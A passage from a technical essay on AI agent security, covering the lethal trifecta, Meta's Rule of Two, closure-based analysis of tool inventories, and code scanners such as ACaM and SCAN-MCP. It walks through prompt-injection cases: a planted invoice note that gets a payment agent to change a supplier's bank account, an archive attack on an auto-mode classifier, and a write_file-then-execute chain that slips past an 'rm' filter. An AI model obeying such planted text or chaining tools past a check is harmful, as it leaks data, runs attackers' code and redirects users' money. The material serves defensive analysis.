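An agent with [B] and [C] but no untrusted input can do as much damage as one with all three. The rule allows such an agent because no outsider can steer it, but the model could still delete a production database by mistake.

### Is any pair of properties safe?

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair "safe". Willison welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, and prompt injection can do worse. But he objected to one pair, because an agent that takes untrusted input and can change state can do harm even without access to private data. He added that making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

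Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without [B] may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Suppose an agent reads public web pages and can delete files in its owner's project folder, none of them secret. If [B] meant only private data, the agent would have two properties and the rule would allow it, yet a planted instruction could destroy a month's work. Under Ayzenberg's reading, the folder is a sensitive system because losing it would hurt, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. This reading makes the rule harder to apply, because the owner has to ask what would hurt to lose or alter as well as what is secret, and the tool list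 doesn't contain the answer.

Ayzenberg's reading also protects only the agent's user. Meta's examples of allowed designs include a research assistant that works in a browser without the user's logins, fills in forms and sends requests to arbitrary addresses. A planted instruction could make the assistant use those requests to attack someone else's website. Willison is therefore right to object to the "safe" label, but the rule is still sound as a minimum standard for protecting the user.

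The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, proposes a stricter rule. It advises against any agent that takes in untrusted data and can either run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, including the agent's own host machine. Many coding agents would fail this rule.

### When a person supervises

Meta warns that obeying its rule is not a "finish line". The rule doesn't address the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and a design that satisfies it can still fail, for instance if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta's example travel assistant depends on such confirmations. It searches the web and knows the user's private details, but counts as having only [A] and [B] because a person must confirm each booking or payment.

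People seem to be poor at this. In an August post, Willison reports a study Anthropic published on its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, would have blocked 89% of the harmful actions.

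That result suggests that an automatic check could satisfy the supervision clause better than a tired user. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and later that month Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that worked 80% of the time. The attack tricked the agent into unpacking an archive and running apparently harmless code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. Neither kind of supervisor is reliable enough to make an agent with all three properties safe.

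### What pooling the labels loses

Neither rule accounts for which data can reach which outlet. For example, two agents might both read public support tickets and a private customer table, but one can reply to whoever wrote a ticket, while the other can only publish one number a day on a status page. Both have the full trifecta, but the first could leak the whole table in one reply and the second only a few digits a day. To tell them apart, an owner has to trace the data from tool to tool, as methods such as toxic flow analysis do.

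Pooling can also miss a danger when several agents divide the work. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. The email agent reads suppliers' messages but can't reach the firm's records or its bank. Other agents see private records and can approve payments, make them or edit the bank's list of payees, but they never read email. Each agent on its own obeys the Rule of Two.

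The agents pass text to one another, however, so Alhindi applies the rule to the team. Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and R(P) the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if

some agent in R(U) ∩ R(P) can change state or send data out.

Four of the five agents meet this condition. To test the prediction, Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The email came from the supplier's usual address, as if the attacker had taken over the mailbox, so a list of trusted senders would not have stopped it. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of them the agent changed the account. No money went to the wrong account, because the team had approved the invoices with the old account details, but the next payment would have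 gone to the new account.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple parser that passes on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, the note reached no agent and no account changed. All the agents ran on gpt-4o-mini, an old, small model, so the rate of 7 in 40 means little for current systems. The attack's path depended on the links between the agents, so it would exist with any model.

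#### How many agents have all three properties

Few connectors have all three properties on their own. Zhao and colleagues confirmed all three in only two of their 1,360 MCP servers, though this count, like their others, is a minimum. Willison gives the example of GitHub's server, which can read strangers' issues, access private code and publish the result. Still, most users create the combination themselves by adding connectors.

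By contrast, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 finished agents, commercial and publicly available, in ten classes and found the trifecta in 98 of them. In eight classes, every agent had it. The two exceptions were a general assistant and a data engineering agent.

The 98% is good evidence that the trifecta flags nearly every agent on the market. According to the scoring method of Adversa AI, the security company that hosts the project, assessors judged each agent's documented default configuration and did not attack the agents. The project chose agents to represent the market, not at random, and it sometimes describes the third property as executing tools and sometimes as having any default channel out. Buyers also change the defaults, and Neelou told Help Net Security, for its report *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent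 security bar* (2026), that the deployed product often has a different security posture. The figure therefore doesn't support the report's stronger claim that one hostile document is enough to compromise almost any of them.

A rule that flags 98 of 100 agents can't help a buyer choose among them. Neelou and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent executes tools and whether it does so in a sandbox, and they find that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variation in potential damage. Part of that result comes from the damage score itself, which gives code execution a weight of 20% and file access 15%. The suggestion is still reasonable, because an agent with a shell on its owner's laptop can do far more harm than one that can only answer tickets, even if both have the trifecta.

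## Calculating what a set of tools can reach

The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two each test for one fixed pattern of labels. An owner may worry about other outcomes, and some tools, such as a shell, have abilities that their labels omit. A more general method starts with the abilities in the inventory, applies explicit rules about what those abilities make possible together, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set, called the closure, contains everything the inventory can reach under those rules.

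### Computing a closure

Let A be the set of abilities in the inventory and F the set of forbidden outcomes. Each rule has the form "these abilities together yield that one". Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, defines the closure cl(A) as the smallest set that contains A and to which no rule can add anything. To compute it, start with C₀ = A and build each following set by

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {everything that some rule yields from members of Cᵢ}.

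Stop when a round adds nothing. The inventory is safe if

cl(A) ∩ F = ∅,

which means that the closure contains no forbidden outcome.

Five abilities are enough for the example assistant. (S and W have different meanings here from the ones they had in the formula for the Rule of Two.)

- **U:** reads text an attacker could have written
- **P:** reads private data
- **S:** sends data out
- **W:** writes to a memory that later sessions read
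- **X:** runs code

Five rules connect them to three forbidden outcomes: a leak, lasting influence over the agent, and execution of an attacker's code.

1. U yields steering, meaning that the attacker chooses the agent's next calls.
2. Steering, P and S together yield a leak.
3. Steering and W together yield lasting influence.
4. Steering and X together yield code execution.
5. X yields P, S and W, if the shell is unrestricted.

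Rule 1 is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that the model obeys any planted text it reads.

The calendar reader supplies U and P, and the file reader also supplies P, so A starts as {U, P}. In the first round, rule 1 adds steering. In the second round, no rule adds anything, because rule 2 requires S, rule 3 requires W, and rules 4 and 5 require X, none of which are in A. The closure is {U, P, steering}, which contains none of the forbidden outcomes. The table shows what happens when the owner adds one more tool to this pair.

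| Tool added | New ability | First round adds | Second round adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Steering | Nothing |
| Web fetch | S | Steering | Leak |
| Memory | W | Steering | Lasting influence |
| Shell | X | Steering, S, W | Leak, lasting influence, code execution |

The shell row shows why the procedure has to repeat. Running code is not a condition in the rule for leaks, but the shell yields S in the first round, and S meets that rule's last condition in the second.

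An owner can also read a derivation backwards to see what to change. The leak in the shell row depends on S, which came only from the shell, so cutting off the shell's network access removes the leak but leaves code execution possible. In the starting closure, rules 2, 3 and 4 each lack exactly one item, so the owner knows in advance that the next connector to add S, W or X will make something forbidden possible.

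#### Missing rules and wrong labels

A closure contains only what its rules produce. Under the five rules above, an agent with only a shell would pass, because nothing gives it U. But a shell can download a stranger's web page, so rule 5 should also yield U. The omission is harmless in the example only because the calendar already supplies U.

Someone has to supply the rules, because the model links tools only at runtime and the tools' source code doesn't show those links. In an example from *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), `write_file` and `execute_command` become linked when the agent saves a file with one and runs it with the other. Scanners can recover each tool's labels from its code, but not a rule such as "steering and the ability to write startup files yield code execution".

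Wrong labels can be just as damaging. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and limits where each piece of data may go. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result may go only where both could go. The program relies on a file of labels for the tools. With labels written by experts, it blocked every attack in the tests, but with naive labels it blocked only 27.3%.

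### Two safe sets can make an unsafe one

Spera's central theorem, published in March 2026, is that safety is not compositional: two sets of abilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The smallest case has three items, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden, and a single rule by which u₁ and u₂ together yield f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁},

cl({u₂}) = {u₂},

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

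The first two closures do not contain f but the third does, which proves the theorem. No smaller case exists, because any such case needs two different abilities and a separate forbidden outcome.

The assistant's memory tool, which has only W, reaches nothing forbidden on its own, and neither does the calendar reader, but together they allow lasting influence. A company that reviews connectors one at a time could approve both without making a mistake in either review. Jiang and colleagues describe the same failure with a leak, in which an agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary outside, and each call passes its own permission check.

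#### Why links between pairs are not enough

Security diagrams often use arrows from one ability to another, where an arrow means that having the first is sufficient to get the second. No diagram of this kind can express the three-item case. Suppose one could. Since u₁ alone does not reach f, no path leads from u₁ to f, and the same holds for u₂. But any path that starts from the set {u₁, u₂} has to start at one of its two members. The pair therefore can't reach f either, which contradicts the rule. More generally, with arrows alone,

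cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B),

so combining two safe sets would always be safe.

An analyst can add an artificial node for "has both u₁ and u₂", but must then ensure it switches on only when both are present, which restates the missing rule.

Testing abilities two at a time has a similar weakness. In the worked example, {U, P}, {U, S} and {P, S} are all safe, yet {U, P, S} allows a leak.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is familiar from logic and that security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined rights for decades. The paper contributes an exact statement of the problem for agents assembled from parts. Spera also examined 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several earlier results together. These were ordinary tasks, such as looking up several things before answering, so the figure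 shows that joint requirements are common in tool use but doesn't measure how often they are dangerous.

### One closure instead of a million subsets

An agent can use any combination of its tools. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, concludes that a proper analysis must consider every possible subset of the tools, known as the "power set". With 20 tools, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, which seems to make the analysis impractical.

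One closure is enough to cover them all. Rules only ever add things, so a larger set of abilities can't have a smaller closure:

if A ⊆ B, then cl(A) ⊆ cl(B).

If the closure of all 20 tools contains nothing forbidden, neither does the closure of any subset. The owner therefore does not need to examine each combination separately, even though any combination could occur, as Invariant Labs notes.

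The single computation is fast. The program gives each rule a counter of unmet conditions, which starts at three for the leak rule. Whenever the program reaches a new ability, it lowers the counter of every rule that needs that ability by one, and a rule fires when its counter hits zero. For n abilities and outcomes, and m rules with at most k conditions each, the work grows in proportion to n + mk.

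If the 20 tools are unsafe together, the program can identify a set of tools responsible. It leaves out each tool in turn, recomputes the closure, and drops the tool for good if the remaining tools are still unsafe. After 20 more closures, the remaining tools form a minimal unsafe set, which removing any one tool would make safe. Other minimal unsafe sets may exist, so the owner should recompute the closure of the whole inventory after each fix.

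#### What is hard

Under Spera's own definition, deciding whether a given set B is a minimal unsafe set takes |B| + 1 closures, each quick to compute. One closure shows whether B is unsafe, and one more for each member shows whether B becomes safe without it. Spera claims that the problem is coNP-complete. Problems of this kind have short proofs for the answer "no", but no one knows a fast general way to confirm "yes". The claim is therefore false unless all such problems turn out to be easy.

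The construction in Spera's proof does show that a different question is hard, namely whether every choice of at most k tools from a catalogue is safe. Each tool in the construction satisfies some of the requirements on a list, and the forbidden outcome needs all of them. Finding k tools that together satisfy the whole list is a classic hard problem known as hitting set. One unsafe choice is enough to show that the answer is no, but confirming that every choice is safe may require an enormous search.

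A company faces this question if it lets employees pick any five connectors from a large store. The question is easy to answer with five abilities to track, because there are only 32 possible sets of labels, but it becomes hard as the number of distinct abilities grows. Without the limit of k connectors, it is easy again, because computing one closure of the whole catalogue answers it.

Even a few abilities can produce a huge number of bad combinations. The tools that Zhao and colleagues confirmed in their survey give an owner about 37.6 million ways to pick one untrusted source, one reader of private data and one sender, nearly all of them with three different tools. Computing the closure of the inventory an agent actually has is therefore better than keeping a list of forbidden combinations.

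### Updating the result when a tool changes

In a second paper, Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, translates the rules into Datalog, a simple logic language of facts and if-then rules. The abilities in the inventory become facts, and rule 3 becomes

has(steering) ∧ has(W) ⇒ has(lasting influence).

Spera proves that the translation works exactly in both directions, so established methods for Datalog apply to closures.

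Security analysts have used the language this way for years. MulVAL, an open-source tool for computer networks, represents the state of the system as facts and an attacker's possible steps as rules. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) explains that its output shows exactly which facts and rules lead to a compromise. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that a 2025 framework called ATAG extends MulVAL to systems of AI agents. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) notes that these tools avoid listing every system state but assume that someone has already written the facts and rules. The same difficulty applies to agent systems.

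The translation helps most when the inventory changes. Adding a tool is the simple case because the old closure stays valid, so the program adds the new abilities and continues from there. If the inventory doesn't meet a new rule's conditions, the program only has to check those conditions.

Removing a tool takes more care, because another tool may supply the same ability. Suppose the assistant has both web fetch and the shell, and the owner removes web fetch. The standard method, called Delete and Re-derive, first deletes everything that depended on web fetch, including S and the leak, then looks for other ways to derive what it deleted. The shell still yields S, so the method restores both S and the leak, which removing web fetch did not prevent.

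For only a verdict on 20 tools, recomputing from scratch would be just as practical as updating. The savings Spera describes apply to a fuller report that also examines every ability the agent lacks and computes what adding it would unlock. Recomputing that report takes about one closure for each missing ability. According to Spera, updating it takes about one closure for each item the change affects, which is far fewer when the change is local.

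MulVAL's rules can also contain variables, unlike those in Spera's version. With variables, an owner can write a single rule that an agent leaks any data D if it is steered, can read D and can send to an outsider. Without them, an owner who wants to distinguish a public price list from a customer table has to treat "reads the price list" and "reads the customer table" as separate abilities and write a rule for each.

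### Toxic flow analysis

A closure shows that the ingredients of an attack are present, but not the order of calls or what each tool passes to the next. Invariant Labs introduced toxic flow analysis in July 2025 to examine these sequences of calls. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way to send that data out. Each tool in the sequence may be working as its publisher intended.

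The analysis first builds a graph of the tools, with arrows showing the orders in which the agent could call them. It then labels each tool by how much its output should be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could serve as a sink. Finally, it searches the graph for sequences of calls that would violate security and scores each one.

Invariant Labs used its analyser to find such a flow in GitHub's MCP server. An attacker plants an issue in a public repository, which leads the agent to copy data from a private repository into a public pull request (a proposed code change).

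This search keeps track of the marks it has passed, unlike the diagrams that Spera's theorem rules out. A sequence that reaches the pull request tool counts only if it has also passed an untrusted source and private data, a combined requirement that arrows alone can't express. The number of candidates is manageable, since 20 tools can fill the three roles in at most 20³ = 8,000 ways, even if one tool may fill several.

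If the model can call any tool after any other and pass along any data, the graph contains every possible arrow, and the result is the same as applying the trifecta to the pooled labels. The graph is more useful when something outside the model restricts the flow. For example, one of the two support agents in the previous section could reply to customers, while the other could only publish a number each day. An analyst can record on the graph that the second agent's arrow from the customer table to the status page carries almost no information, and rank that flow far below the first agent's.

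Toxic flow analysis can also use data from monitoring an agent in operation. This data can reveal routes that the owner missed, but it is weak evidence for deleting an arrow, because an attacker may cause a sequence of calls that ordinary users never would.

Invariant Labs released the method as a preview in its scanner, MCP-scan, without publishing error rates. Even so, *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, calls it a primary technique for examining agents, but places it in the consultancy's "Assess" category.

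### What the study of access rights found in 1976

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked a similar question about computer systems in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They modelled a system as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give another program the right to read it.

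The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could add a particular right to a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system.

Their proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a protection system that imitates any of these machines:

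- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject at the machine's current position.
- Each possible move becomes a command. If the machine moves past the last cell so far, the command creates a new subject.

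The right that stands for the final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question would therefore also solve the unsolvable problem about machines.

The theorem doesn't rule out an answer for a particular system or a restricted class of systems. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, though they considered that class too limited to be realistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this case is. Harrison and colleagues also showed that without commands that create things, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so a program can answer it with a moderate amount of memory but probably needs exponential time in the worst case.

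#### The take-grant model

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, showed that a different set of rules makes the question easy. They observed that simple protection rules can interact in very complex ways, so informal arguments often miss something an adversary can exploit. Their take-grant model represents a system as a graph whose arrows carry rights. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives its four rules:

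- **Take:** if x has the "take" right over y, x can acquire any right that y has over z.
- **Grant:** if x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has over z.
- **Create:** x can create a new node and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights it holds.

An algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether x could ever gain a given right over y, even though subjects can create any number of new nodes. The answer depends only on certain paths in the original graph. Creating nodes may help to carry out a transfer, but it can't connect parts of the graph that had no suitable path between them.

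Bishop reports that Harrison and Ruzzo also studied systems in which nothing is ever deleted. For these systems, the question remains undecidable even if each command checks only two conditions, but it becomes decidable if each checks only one.

| System | Can it create new things? | Can it delete rights? | How hard is the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure of a fixed tool list | No | No | Proportional to the size of the rules |
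| Harrison and colleagues, general case | Yes | Yes | Undecidable |
| Harrison and colleagues, no creation | No | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Harrison and Ruzzo, two conditions per command | Yes | No | Undecidable |
| Harrison and Ruzzo, one condition per command | Yes | No | Decidable |
| Take-grant | Yes | Yes | Proportional to the size of the graph |

A fixed tool list is one of the easy cases. Its rules have several conditions, but they only add abilities, and the set of possible abilities is finite, so the calculation must stop.

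Bishop also separates the transfer of rights from the transfer of information. Under one rule, called "pass", a subject that can read from z and write to x can move information from z to x, even though x never gains the right to read z. This distinction matters for agents because an agent can read a private file and post its contents on a public page. Checking who has permission to open the file would not reveal the leak.

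### When an agent can add to its own tools

Several recent results seem to contradict the claim that tool lists are easy to analyse. *SoK* proves that no algorithm can determine, for an arbitrary agent, whether it will stay within a fixed set of permissions on every input. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves related results for agents that can run general programs. One example is an agent that runs a harmless program and starts a dangerous one only if the first finishes. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires knowing whether the first program ever finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for every program.

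These theorems concern what an agent will do, whereas a closure concerns what it could do if the attacker chose its calls. Calculating the closure therefore doesn't require predicting the model or the programs it runs, but it does produce false alarms. An agent that has a shell and reads strangers' text fails the test even if it never runs anything dangerous. A pass is more valuable than a failure because, if the labels and rules are complete, the agent cannot reach the forbidden outcome whatever the model does.

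Franco and Gershenson also show why an approved list of tools gives little protection if it includes an interpreter, a tool that runs any program it receives as data. The agent calls only approved tools, but the data it passes to the interpreter can be a harmful program. The closure therefore labels the interpreter X without trying to separate good programs from bad ones. Real agents have limited memory and running time, which makes exact prediction possible in principle, but Franco and Gershenson prove that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, even for someone who can read the agent's full description.

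An agent that can install tools has no fixed list of them, so its owner has to analyse what the list could become. One way is to add a rule that steering and the ability to install tools together yield every ability in the catalogue. Suppose the example assistant has only its calendar reader, its file reader and an installer, and the catalogue includes web fetch, memory and a shell. The first round adds steering, the second adds S, W and X, and the third adds all three forbidden outcomes. An unrestricted installer is therefore as dangerous as a shell. The owner can drop the rule if a person must recompute the closure and approve each installation before it happens.

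If anyone can publish to the catalogue, its present contents don't show which tools may be added later, so the owner should assume that it offers every ability. The calculation still ends, because the set of abilities is finite however many tools are published, but the result is less precise.

Creating agents need not have the same effect. Bishop describes another model of access rights in which the safety question remains decidable under two restrictions on creation: a child never has more rights than its parent, and one type of subject can't create a second type that can lead back to the first. The first restriction is more useful for agents. If every sub-agent gets only abilities its parent already has, the whole team has the same closure as the parent, however many sub-agents there are. If a sub-agent has its own login or connector, the owner has to add its abilities to A and compute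 the closure again.

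## Finding out what a tool does from its code

The labels in an inventory are only as accurate as the owner's knowledge of each tool. That knowledge usually comes from the tool's description, but the code determines what the tool does when the agent calls it, and the Model Context Protocol has no way of checking that the description matches the code.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

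Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, cite a rate of 10% to 13%. That range joins two studies that counted different things.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and found a mismatch in 1,907, or 9.93%. Another 2,170 of the tools had no description. Excluding those, the mismatch rate was 11.2%.

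*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that worked out what the code of each of 10,240 servers could do and measured how much of that the documentation mentioned. In 1,393 servers (13.6%), the documentation covered less than 80%. "Documentation" here means files written for people, such as the README, not the tool descriptions that a server sends to the model.

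The two percentages are therefore similar largely by chance. Shi and colleagues' result is 35% when counted by server, because a server counts if it has even one mismatched tool.

Many mismatches don't enlarge the attack surface. The most common kind, 35.4% of the cases, is a description that promises more than the code delivers, such as a tool that claims to search local and cloud files but searches only local ones. Side effects that the description omits make up 24.8%, or about 2.5% of all the tools. For an owner labelling an inventory, 2.5% is a more relevant figure than 10%, though it is a minimum, since a false promise can also concern a safeguard. Several of the cases in the two studies would change a label:

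- A tool with the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" uploads the file to an outside service, which makes it a sink.
- A tool that should only repeat a message also returns a secret key from the server's settings, so it reaches private data.
- A tool that places orders on a financial exchange promises to ask for the user's approval first, but its code submits the order immediately.
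- A connector whose documentation describes read-only access to GitHub contains a function that changes user information.

A tool's description can differ from its code even when the publisher is honest. Developers change code and forget to update the description, or describe a feature they never finish. Popular servers can have this problem too. Li and colleagues found 19 servers with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub, and the documentation of five of them covered less than 80% of what the code did.

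Comparing a tool's description with its code is hard to automate. When Shi and colleagues asked a language model only whether the two were consistent, it found 47% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample. Asking only whether they were inconsistent caught every mismatch, but about a fifth of the alarms were false. Their program, DCIChecker, asks both questions and uses a third to settle disagreements. In the same sample, 8 of the 200 tools it flagged were false alarms, and 5 of the 200 it passed had mismatches. If those rates held for every tool with a description, the true share of mismatches would be about 13%, although five misses are few to base an estimate on.

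### ACaM: following a secret from tool to tool

Checking each description against its code still treats tools one at a time. ACaM, which researchers at IBM and Pennsylvania State University published in November 2026, ignores the descriptions and works out from the source code what a whole agent can do. Santra and colleagues explain it with an agent that has two tools:

- `get_news` returns headlines. It reads an API token (a password for a program) from the computer's settings, saves it in a shared store called `STATE`, and sends it to the news service to log in.
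- `sync_prefs` saves the user's preferences by posting everything in `STATE` to a preferences service.

Each tool does roughly what its description promises. Together they deliver the news token to a preferences service that has no use for it.

#### Mapping the channels

ACaM first divides the agent into components and conduits. The components are the tools, the main program and the model. Conduits are the channels through which data enters or leaves a function. The example has four conduits: the setting that holds the token, the shared store, and the web requests to each of the two services.

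Each conduit gets one of three starting labels. SECRET covers credentials and similar data, INTERNAL covers data that stays inside the agent, and PUBLIC covers outside channels that an attacker may be able to reach. The setting that holds the token is SECRET because its name identifies a credential, the two web requests are PUBLIC, and the shared store is INTERNAL by default.

Fixed rules propose a label for each conduit, a language model proposes another, and ACaM keeps the higher one:

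label = max(rule's label, model's label), where PUBLIC < INTERNAL < SECRET.

The model can raise a label but never lower it. For example, it may flag a password stored in a variable with an uninformative name, which a rule would miss, but it can't mark a known credential as harmless. This restriction makes sense because a label that is too low can hide a leak from every later stage, while one that is too high may cause a false alarm, which someone can check later. The restriction also limits what a hostile publisher could achieve by writing a reassuring comment in the code to mislead the model.

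A web page is PUBLIC but may contain planted instructions, so ACaM tracks secrets on their way out separately from strangers' text on its way to the model or its memory. With only one scale, combining a web page with a secret would produce SECRET, with no record that a stranger wrote part of the result.

#### Filling in what each tool can do

Next, ACaM prepares a form for each component, listing 19 standard properties such as whether the component reads secrets, contacts outside services or runs generated code. A language model looks at the whole agent and adds questions specific to it. In the example, one added question is whether a secret could pass from one tool to the other through the shared store.

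ACaM then follows the data through the code, examining any component that writes to a channel before the components that read from it. `get_news` writes the token into an entry in `STATE`, so ACaM raises that entry from INTERNAL to SECRET, and `sync_prefs` then reads a secret. ACaM tracks each entry separately, so the user's language setting in the same store doesn't become a secret too.

Some answers follow directly from these facts, and ACaM locks them. Others depend on what the code is for. For example, a program that only follows data can't distinguish a check on a user's role from a check on a user's language, but only the role check controls access. The language model fills in these answers one component at a time, and it can make an answer depend on another component. Conventional analysis runs again after each call to the model, so the model can't overturn a locked answer.

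In the last stage, ACaM passes settled answers between components until nothing changes, much as the closure calculation does with abilities.

| Question | After the model's answers | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Does `get_news` read a secret? | Yes | Yes |
| Does `get_news` itself leak a secret? | No, it sends the token only to log in | No |
| Does `sync_prefs` read a secret? | No, unless `get_news` stores one | Yes |
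| Does `sync_prefs` leak a secret? | No, unless `get_news` stores one | Yes |
| Does `get_news` pass on a secret that later leaks? | No, unless `sync_prefs` leaks it | Yes |

`get_news` stores a secret. This determines the third and fourth answers, and the fourth answer determines the fifth. A search of the finished graph returns the full route from the token's setting to the preferences service.

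#### What UNKNOWN means

Every yes-or-no answer starts as UNKNOWN and stays that way if the analysis cannot decide, for instance because the answer depends on input that arrives only while the agent is running. UNKNOWN does not rule out a yes, so an owner who computes a closure from these results should count it as a yes.

ACaM is less cautious when a program builds a file's name while it runs. The analysis can't tell which file the program will open. ACaM labels the file INTERNAL, because labelling every such file SECRET would produce too many alarms. It can therefore miss a tool that opens a password file this way.

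#### How well it works

Santra and colleagues collected 43 agents from public code repositories, with about six tools each, but the main accuracy figures come from smaller sets. The researchers tested how well ACaM fills in its forms by comparing its answers with forms they had filled in by hand for 24 agents, made up of ten of the originals and 14 variants in which they had planted leaks. ACaM reached a macro-F1 of 98.3%. F1 combines the share of reported answers that are right with the share of right answers that the program found, and the macro version gives rare answers the same weight as common ones. Conventional analysis alone scored 93.4%. Language models alone scored 81.4%, even though the researchers chose the best of 12 set-ups for each agent.

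In a second test, each method had to identify the planted leaks. The score is the share of seven facts about each leak that the method got right, such as the secret, the exit and the sequence of steps between them, with half credit for partial answers. ACaM scored 0.980 on the 14 variants, and the best language-model baseline scored 0.903. Most of the difference came from the sequence of steps. The language models failed to give the full sequence 40% of the time, against 7% for ACaM, but they usually named the secret and the exit correctly. A language model alone may therefore be nearly as useful to an owner who only wants to know that a leak exists. The same researchers built ACaM and planted the leaks, so neither score is much evidence of how well a method finds kinds of leaks they didn't think of.

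In the 43 unmodified agents, ACaM reported 123 routes to code execution or exposed credentials, and the researchers checked by hand that each one exists in the code. It also reported about 1,800 less severe routes, which only a second language model checked. Of these, 1,692 are routes by which outside text can reach the model. Almost any useful agent has such routes, so these findings add little to what an owner could learn from the tool list.

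The best evidence is ten working exploits against nine of the agents. Six of the exploits run an attacker's code. In one, a poisoned search result leads the agent to run code in an interpreter without a sandbox. Seven of the ten need only public inputs, such as a web page or a message to the agent. The other three need an attacker who can already change files that the agent reads. Two of these never involve the model, because the agent loads a tampered file at startup and immediately runs the file's code.

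All ten exploits worked with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 after the researchers made the wording of some attacks subtler. They did not try stronger models. The exploits therefore show that these compromises are possible, but not how often a current frontier model would comply.

### SCAN-MCP: searching 10,121 servers for tool chains

ACaM examines one agent in depth, while SCAN-MCP, the program behind *Agent Smith in Action*, covers far more code in less detail. It analysed 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, looking for flaws in single tools and in tool chains, in which one call uses what an earlier call produced or changed.

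The simplest chain uses `write_file` and `execute_command`, the pair from the previous section. `execute_command` rejects any shell command that contains a dangerous word, such as `rm`, which deletes files. An attacker uses `write_file` to save a script that contains `rm`, then runs the script with `execute_command`. The command contains only the script's name, so it passes the check, and the script deletes the files.

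SCAN-MCP finds such chains in three stages:

1. It locates the code behind each tool. A language model suggests the match, and the program accepts it only after checking it against the source.
2. It lists what each tool takes in and what it can affect. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, it asks a model whether the first could supply something the second uses or make the second possible. It then searches for chains of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end in a harmful action.
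3. A model writes a test for each candidate, with the calls to make and a visible result to look for, such as a new file. Only then does the candidate count as a report.

The program reported 27,123 possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involve tool chains. To check the reports' accuracy, the researchers drew a sample of 100 servers and tested all 150 reports for those servers in an isolated virtual machine. They reproduced the predicted result for 105 of the 130 single-tool reports and 19 of the 20 tool-chain reports, or 124 (83%) in total. Some of the rest may also be real, because a test counted as a failure if the researchers lacked a login or a service it needed.

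Multiplying 27,123 by 83% would give a poor estimate of the total number of flaws, because several reports can describe the same flaw and the sample is too small to represent the largest servers. Servers with 50 or more tools accounted for 31% of all tool-chain reports but none of the 20 in the sample. The 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers.

As a control for those 19 chains, the researchers reset the machine to its starting state, kept the attacker's privileges the same and called only the last tool in each chain, with varied inputs. The last call never worked alone, although the full chain had worked in all 19 cases. This is direct evidence from real servers for Spera's point about combinations. A reviewer who tested only `execute_command` would have seen it correctly refuse `rm`.

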